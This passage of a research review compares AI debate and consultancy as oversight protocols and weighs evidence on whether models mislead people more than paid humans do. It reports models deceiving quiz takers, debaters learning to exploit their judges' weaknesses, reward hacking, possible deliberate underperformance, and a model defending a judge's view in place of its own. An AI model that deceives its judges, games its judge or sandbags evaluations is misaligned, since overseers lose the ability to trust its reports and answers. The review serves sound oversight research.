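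The two models also learned different habits in training. By the end, the debating model quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant came to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its tactics did not transfer well to a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that it had learned the weaknesses of the judge it trained against.

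Arnesen and colleagues tried several reward formulas. A debater rewarded for the judge's confidence beat one rewarded for the logarithm of that confidence 59 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that the logarithmic scores on the New York leaderboards were also a poor way to motivate people.

Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge evidence for both answers, and the rebuttals added little. When the judge read arguments side by side from two consultants who had not seen each other's cases, accuracy was 75 percent, two points below debate.

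Larger training experiments followed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, when another model supplied the feedback, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It lists making judges harder to exploit as future work. Other researchers trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 and improved accuracy, but Carro and colleagues note in their review of this work that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

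### People judging newer models

Two recent experiments again used human judges, this time on real-world questions with no hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When judges with mainstream views stayed wrong, their confidence grew about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

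Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 tested both debate and consultancy. Debate raised human accuracy to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Dishonest consultants may have misled as many people as honest ones corrected, or neither may have changed many minds, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

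| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Models | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3, trained by self-play | A trained model | 77% | 68% |
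| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | AI models | People | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 58% | 49% |

The questions differ from row to row, so a lower figure further down does not mean that debate is getting worse. The gap within each row is more informative, and debate has done better in every row since 2023.

Carro and colleagues still had to counteract the models' honesty. They worried that a debater trained to be truthful would drift towards its opponent's position and end up restating it, so they required each debater to keep to a general stance throughout. For example, a debater with a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

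Models also can't replace human judges here. The same debates raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, tested whether models argue less effectively when they are assigned a position. The team asked four models 300 contentious questions, including moral dilemmas, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then argued both for and against their beliefs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

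All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. If this also holds for factual questions, researchers who assign a model the wrong answer will underestimate how persuasive it would be if it believed that answer.

The judge's own views may also explain the result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question between 78 and 86 percent of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' views, which seems likely for models with similar training, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without having to decide a debate, it rated those written *against* the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. So the models did not seem to put less work into positions they rejected.

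The questions had no right answers, so the experiment does not show whether better arguments would have produced more wrong verdicts. It does show that letting a model choose its side does not guarantee that it will argue sincerely. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own.

### Dropping the assigned position

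Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not assign positions. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic says whether it agrees and why, while open consultancy has no critic. In both settings, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with solutions a computer can check.

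Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The table shows the gain from adding a critic.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
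| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancy and 31 percent in debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing.

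Elasky and colleagues argue that open consultancy is a fairer baseline, because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it rejects can make consultancy look worse than it is. They are right if the aim is to supervise models that make honest mistakes, and the fairer baseline makes the three gains more impressive. But they did not compare open positions with assigned ones, so their results don't show whether dropping the assignment improved the arguments.

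Letting the proposer choose its position makes the results less useful for measuring deception. The proposer defends a solution it produced in earnest, so when the judge approves a wrong one, both have usually made a mistake. A system that knows the right answer and hides it would behave differently, and this design doesn't require that behaviour. A researcher who wants an upper bound on deception still has to assign the wrong answer and, because an assigned deceiver may be half-hearted, show that the model defended it as well as it could.

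### Elicitation as the counterpart of pay

Elicitation is the prompting, sampling or training that researchers use to get a model's best performance at a task. The deception rate measured with one prompt or training method may be lower than the highest rate the model can achieve, just as a person's may be at a given level of pay. The causes of this shortfall are quite similar in models and people.

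| What can hold a person back | Counterpart in a model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus too small to pay for more work | A single draft, or no training at the task | Add drafts or training and see whether the deception rate rises |
| Confusion about what earns the bonus | A weak prompt | Compare several prompts by how often they win |
| Dislike of lying | Refusals and concessions | Count them, and repeat the test with a model that has had no honesty training |
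| Defending a side they do not believe | An assigned answer the model rejects | Compare its success with questions on which it sincerely holds the wrong answer |

The third check needs a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but doesn't get the usual training to be honest or to refuse requests. Khan and colleagues suggested using such models, as did Kenton and colleagues. The fourth check needs questions of similar difficulty to avoid the problem that Kenton and colleagues had.

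These checks matter because the shortfall can be large. GPT-4's 13 percent in 2023 would have been a badly misleading upper bound for the next year's models. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, self-play alone raised one small model's deception rate by about 14 points.

A bonus is an artificial way to make a person behave like a system optimized to win, whereas developers who adopted the protocol would train models on the judge's approval. A test that only prompts a model therefore leaves out the process most likely to find effective lies. Kenton and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their results.

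### What models make easier to measure

Researchers can vary and record a model's effort much more easily than a person's. They can set the number of drafts to 1, 4 or 16, have the same model argue both sides of every question, and start again from the same point with a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues' experiment used about five million model calls.

Human verdicts remain expensive. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Replacing the annotators with models saves money but changes the result. In consultancy, accuracy was 78 percent with human judges and 54 percent with model judges.

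A plateau is also hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive after 16 drafts. But they had generated the 32-draft version at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, and they suspected this may have hidden further gains. Even a plateau without this problem would apply only to the kinds of argument the model produces from that prompt. Sixteen drafts written in a few moments are unlikely to include anything like the OpenAI team's obfuscated argument. Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might discover such strategies.

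Writing more drafts also cannot rule out the deliberate underperformance that worried Buhl and colleagues, because a model could leave its best lies out of all 16 drafts.

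## Do models mislead people more than paid humans do?

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several hundred people tried to talk strangers into wrong answers on an online quiz. The quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent of the time with a human persuader. The human persuaders were competing for a £10 bonus. If a better bonus would have closed the gap, the result is stronger evidence about the effect of pay than about models' ability to mislead.

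### A quiz with a persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude. Some questions were true-or-false statements. Others offered the right answer and an invented one, for example asking whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether share prices would be higher in two weeks.

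For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Persuaders knew which answer was right, except on the forecasts, where they saw only the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They earned bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to be careful. The set-up is close to consultancy, although the quiz takers had some knowledge of their own and no quotations to check.

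| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

(The second and fourth rows don't quite add up to 100 percent, because the researchers scored forecasts by the recent trend in one and by the actual outcome in the other.)

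People working alone were wrong 29.8 percent of the time. Deceptive human persuaders raised that by 7.8 points and Claude by 15.1, nearly twice as much. Excluding the forecasts, where nobody could know the truth, Claude's deception rate was 40.0 percent and the humans' was 28.2 percent.

A follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave weaker evidence. The experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the kinds of question that appeared in both. DeepSeek succeeded 34.7 percent of the time when arguing for wrong answers, compared with 28.2 percent for the humans. It did no better than the humans when arguing for right answers. The two groups took part at different times, so differences between the quiz takers may explain some of the gap.

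### What the £10 prize was worth

Every persuader received £5 for about half an hour's work, and the 50 most persuasive of the 354 got £10 more. Liu and colleagues describe this as a strong incentive. Persuaders won about 60 percent of their questions on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, one more win out of ten would have raised an average persuader's chance of a prize by about 15 percentage points, worth about £1.50. In 2022, the freelance writers got 50 or 75 cents for each judge they misled.

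But the prize depended partly on luck, because it counted wins with both right and wrong answers, and right answers were much easier to defend. A persuader who drew seven right answers could expect about seven wins, while one who drew three could expect about five. The persuaders with the most wrong answers to defend therefore had the least chance of a prize.

In another respect, the quiz gave persuaders less reason to slack than the freelance job did. Each question lasted at least two minutes whatever the persuader did, so a lazy persuader could not finish early and move on to other paid work. Trying harder took more attention but no more time, and even a small bonus might be enough to make up for the extra attention.

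### Fourteen words per question

The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, usually in about two messages. Claude wrote 70 and DeepSeek 51, although the researchers had told the models to be very concise.

Some of the human persuaders seem not to have been trying. One, arguing for the right answer to a question about what lies southeast of Australia, said only that New Zealand "sounds better" and, when asked how confident they were, replied "very". But a short message can contain an inventive lie. Another persuader had to convince a quiz taker that Charles Darwin did not sail on the Beagle. They said the ship was called the Terrier, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and claimed to have read Darwin's letters to the captain. On the same question, Claude said that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and that the Beagle had belonged to Captain Cook.

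Slow typing explains only part of the difference in length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that champion debaters in a similar chat took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, or 34 words a minute including the time to think. A quiz persuader took turns with a partner for two to three minutes, so had at least a minute to write. At the debaters' pace, that was enough for 34 words, more than twice the 14 that persuaders wrote. Matching Claude's 70 would have taken two minutes of nonstop writing. So low effort, or the habit of keeping chat messages short, could account for the gap between 14 words and 34, and typing speed for most of the gap between 34 and 70.

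It is harder to tell whether the extra words made Claude more persuasive. Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some intermediate factor. Taken alone, word count accounted for about 6.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 points over all questions, and this was on the edge of statistical significance. They then added four other features of the text:

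- emotional tone
- hedges, such as "maybe"
- boosters, such as "really"
- maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely"

With all five variables in the statistical model, word count accounted for 4.8 points and was no longer significant. Maximizers accounted for 1.4 points and were significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident style may have contributed to its advantage, and that length alone was not enough to explain it.

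That reading gives too little weight to length. The estimate for word count was still more than three times the estimate for maximizers, but much less precise. Claude wrote five times as much as the people did, so few human chats were as long as a typical chat with Claude, and the analysis could hardly separate the effect of length from Claude's other differences from people. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also count against the confidence explanation. The AI models used fewer maximizers than people did, and adjusting for maximizers, boosters and hedges did not reduce the models' lead.

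Even a clear effect of length would not settle the question of effort. A persuader may write little because they are bored, type slowly or can't think of anything to say, and a bonus helps mainly with boredom.

### A lead that shrank

Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, and its lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank at a similar pace. The human persuaders did equally well throughout.

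The models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers. In a study by Liu and colleagues, some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before this happened and 60.5 percent afterwards. There was no comparable drop with human persuaders. Nobody told the quiz takers the right answers until the end, so they must have learned to distrust Claude from the questions they already knew.

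Recognising the AI doesn't seem to have been the cause. About 91 percent of Claude's partners guessed they were talking to an AI, but so did half of the people talking to a human, and that half was no harder to persuade. Quiz takers may have learned from the models' repetitive phrasing.

Human persuaders' success didn't decline as the quiz went on, which is some evidence that they didn't get bored or tired. But their success would also have held steady if they had made little effort throughout.

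### World champions and a £1,000 prize

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. They tested whether frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could change opinions on ten British policy questions more than the humans could. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

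By design, the first group of persuaders had almost the same bonus as the persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz. The other groups had more skill, more preparation and much more money at stake.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10 percent | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | Four prizes of £250 to £1,000, and about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
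| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | The same prizes | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | The same prizes, and about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | The same prizes, and about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | – | – | About 13 |

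The tournament started with 1,154 people and eliminated most of them over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that every group argued about. The models still beat every group, leading the random laypeople by 8.2 points and the coached debaters by 4.1.

The payment per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect relative to the AI's. A debater who caught up with the models would have earned £15 per conversation instead of £8.50, or about £120 more over the roughly 18 conversations each debater held. The scheme therefore rewarded every improvement, and no oversight experiment has matched the scale of its rewards.

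But Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary skill and pay separately. The second group had twice the first group's wage and a top prize a hundred times larger, but they had also won their places in a tournament and practiced for three hours. Any of these differences could have produced the extra 2.5 points. The canvassers had by far the highest wage and did worse than the debaters, but they were not paid per conversation. The researchers could have isolated the effect of money by offering half of the tournament's top performers the same terms as the random laypeople.

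The experiment came close to isolating the effect of coaching, because the same debaters argued before and after it for the same basic pay. Over eight hours, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had changed minds, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more factual claims. In a direct before-and-after comparison, they gained 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so these changes helped little, if at all.

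The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because a group average could hide a few people who beat the models, but they found no convincing case. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Their main method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were nominally significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

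In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

### Slowing the model down

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the models had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, averaging 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

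This is strong evidence that the models outperformed experts because they could write more. People can't write 294 words in a second, even for a bonus.

The researchers think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed ones about 12, and across 13 groups of people and models, those that made more claims changed opinions more. But the reported increase after coaching implies that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, and they still tied with the slowed models. Either additional claims soon stop adding much, or the debaters made up for having fewer in some other way.

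The rules of the experiment also slowed people down. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting, which kept persuaders from handing the job to a chatbot but also from using paragraphs they had prepared. Persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply.

Writing quickly helps much less in most oversight experiments than in a live chat. The 2023 New York consultancy experiment limited the length of each turn, so consultants gained nothing by writing quickly. People deceived judges there about as often as GPT-4-Turbo seems to have done in a similar experiment a year later. The models' lead in a live chat is therefore a poor guide to how they would compare with people under a strict length limit.

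The tie does not prove that experts and models are equally good at short arguments, because the researchers told the models to write less but did not train them to argue well in 50 words. Such training might have put the models ahead again.

### When the persuader has to ask questions

Paid people have beaten a model at one kind of persuasion. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) devised a game in which a persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, and the target knows only some. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but a different one if the persuader reveals everything. Revealing only those two facts resembles the selective quotation that worked so well for dishonest consultants in New York.

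In one version, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the other, the persuader had to ask. The model was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that strictly followed its assigned preferences and answered questions but volunteered nothing. In the other two, the targets were people, and the human persuaders earned $15 an hour plus $1 for each success.

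| Target | What the target knew and wanted | Human success | o3 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shown to the persuader | 22% | 65% |
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with their own preferences | Shown | 54% | 94% |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

Against the bot with hidden preferences, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, usually including some it should have held back. This weakness mattered less with human targets, who often volunteered what they wanted. The model's lead over paid persuaders was significant when it could see the target's preferences, but not when they were hidden.

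The figures for human targets are imprecise because some conditions had very few games left after the researchers excluded those in which the target's first choice did not fit their preferences. The 94 percent comes from 18 games. Success also did not always involve deception. Given the facts they had heard, human targets almost never did worse for themselves than the bot would have, and they sometimes did better because some proposals suited both sides.

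The $1 bonus was another weak incentive. Raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points was worth 10 cents, or 24 seconds of work at the hourly wage. Low pay may therefore have contributed to the model's lead in some of these conditions. But o3's score against the same kind of target went from 6 to 65 percent depending on the information it was given, so the size and even the direction of the gap depended heavily on the task. A dishonest consultant has to find out what the judge suspects, and o3 was worse than people at this kind of work. Newer models may not have this weakness.

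### Where paid people kept up

Walter's thesis also includes a comparison in which GPT-4o did no better than people. GPT-4o and human persuaders used the same list of arguments to try to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. The human persuaders were promised $1 if they changed their partner's opinion. A third group of participants only read the list. Afterwards, the three groups' opinions were about equally far from the middle.

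GPT-4o used more arguments per conversation than the people did (a median of five against three), but the more arguments it used, the less it persuaded its partners. This is some evidence against the idea that more claims always persuade better, though GPT-4o may have used more arguments on people who were resisting.

The experiment is a weak test of effort. Reading a list of arguments worked as well as talking to a paid persuader, so a persuader who tried harder may have had little to gain. There was no untreated group to show how much effect any of the three conditions had, and the human persuaders were told not to lie. The experiment does suggest that some of the models' usual advantage comes from thinking of arguments, since that advantage disappeared when everyone had the same ones.

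The wider literature is also mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find models at least as persuasive as people, while others find them less persuasive. It attributes much of the variation to context.

### Opinions, facts and missing opponents

Changing someone's opinion is different from deceiving them about a fact. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence on a person's beliefs or behaviour, manipulation as persuasion that gets around the person's ability to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. By these definitions, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, because their policy questions had no official right answer and participants could have changed their minds for good reasons. Among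 the comparisons with paid people, only Liu and colleagues' quiz directly measured how often someone chose an answer that the persuader knew to be wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check the persuaders' factual claims, and their results still give reason to worry about deception. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to opinion change as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). The New York judges were better protected because they had verified quotations.

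None of these settings had an opposing debater. If two copies of a model argue against each other, the honest one can write as quickly and at as much length as the dishonest one. Claude's advantage over human persuaders in the quiz was 10.3 points with wrong answers and 3.5 points with right ones, but the humans already won 85 percent of the time with right answers, so Claude had little room to do better. We therefore can't tell from the quiz which side would gain more from greater skill in a debate.

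### Could low pay explain the lead?

In the quiz, low effort and lack of skill together could explain all of Claude's lead. Human persuaders raised the error rate by 7.8 points and Claude by 15.1, so the humans would have had to be about twice as effective to match it. Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of about that size among human persuaders, from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached debaters. The tasks are too different for the numbers to carry over exactly, but a similar improvement would have brought the quiz persuaders level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unknown how much of that improvement could be achieved with money alone.

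In the political conversations, low pay can't explain the models' whole lead. Better pay, selection, preparation and coaching together cut it in half, from 8.2 to 4.1 points. Pay was only one of these changes, so it probably accounts for well under half of the lead. The remaining 4.1 points disappeared only when the researchers slowed the models down. Prizes larger than £1,000 might have helped a little, but the coached debaters' extra work had already improved their results very little.

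### What happens to the upper bound

Liu and colleagues' quiz shows that a human deception rate can fail as an upper bound for models. Paid people had a deception rate of 35 percent, while a model that was already publicly available reached 46 percent. A developer who tolerated rates up to 40 percent and tested only paid people would have wrongly concluded that the set-up was within the limit.

The human rate was too low to serve as a limit on Claude's, whether the persuaders were slacking because of their pay or doing their best. The reason matters only for deciding what to do next. Better pay and training might raise the human rate enough if the problem was effort, but spending more on people would not help if the problem was ability.

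In live chats with no length limit, people seem to lack the ability to match the models, at least at changing opinions. Even well-rewarded experts fell short, so a human deception rate in such a chat should not count as an upper bound on the rate for current models. When a protocol strictly limits length, people may come close enough for the bound to be plausible, but researchers would have to test the model under the same limit to confirm it.

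Claude's 46 percent is not an upper bound either. It came from a single prompt, with no training on the quiz and no selection among drafts. The model has also had many stronger successors.
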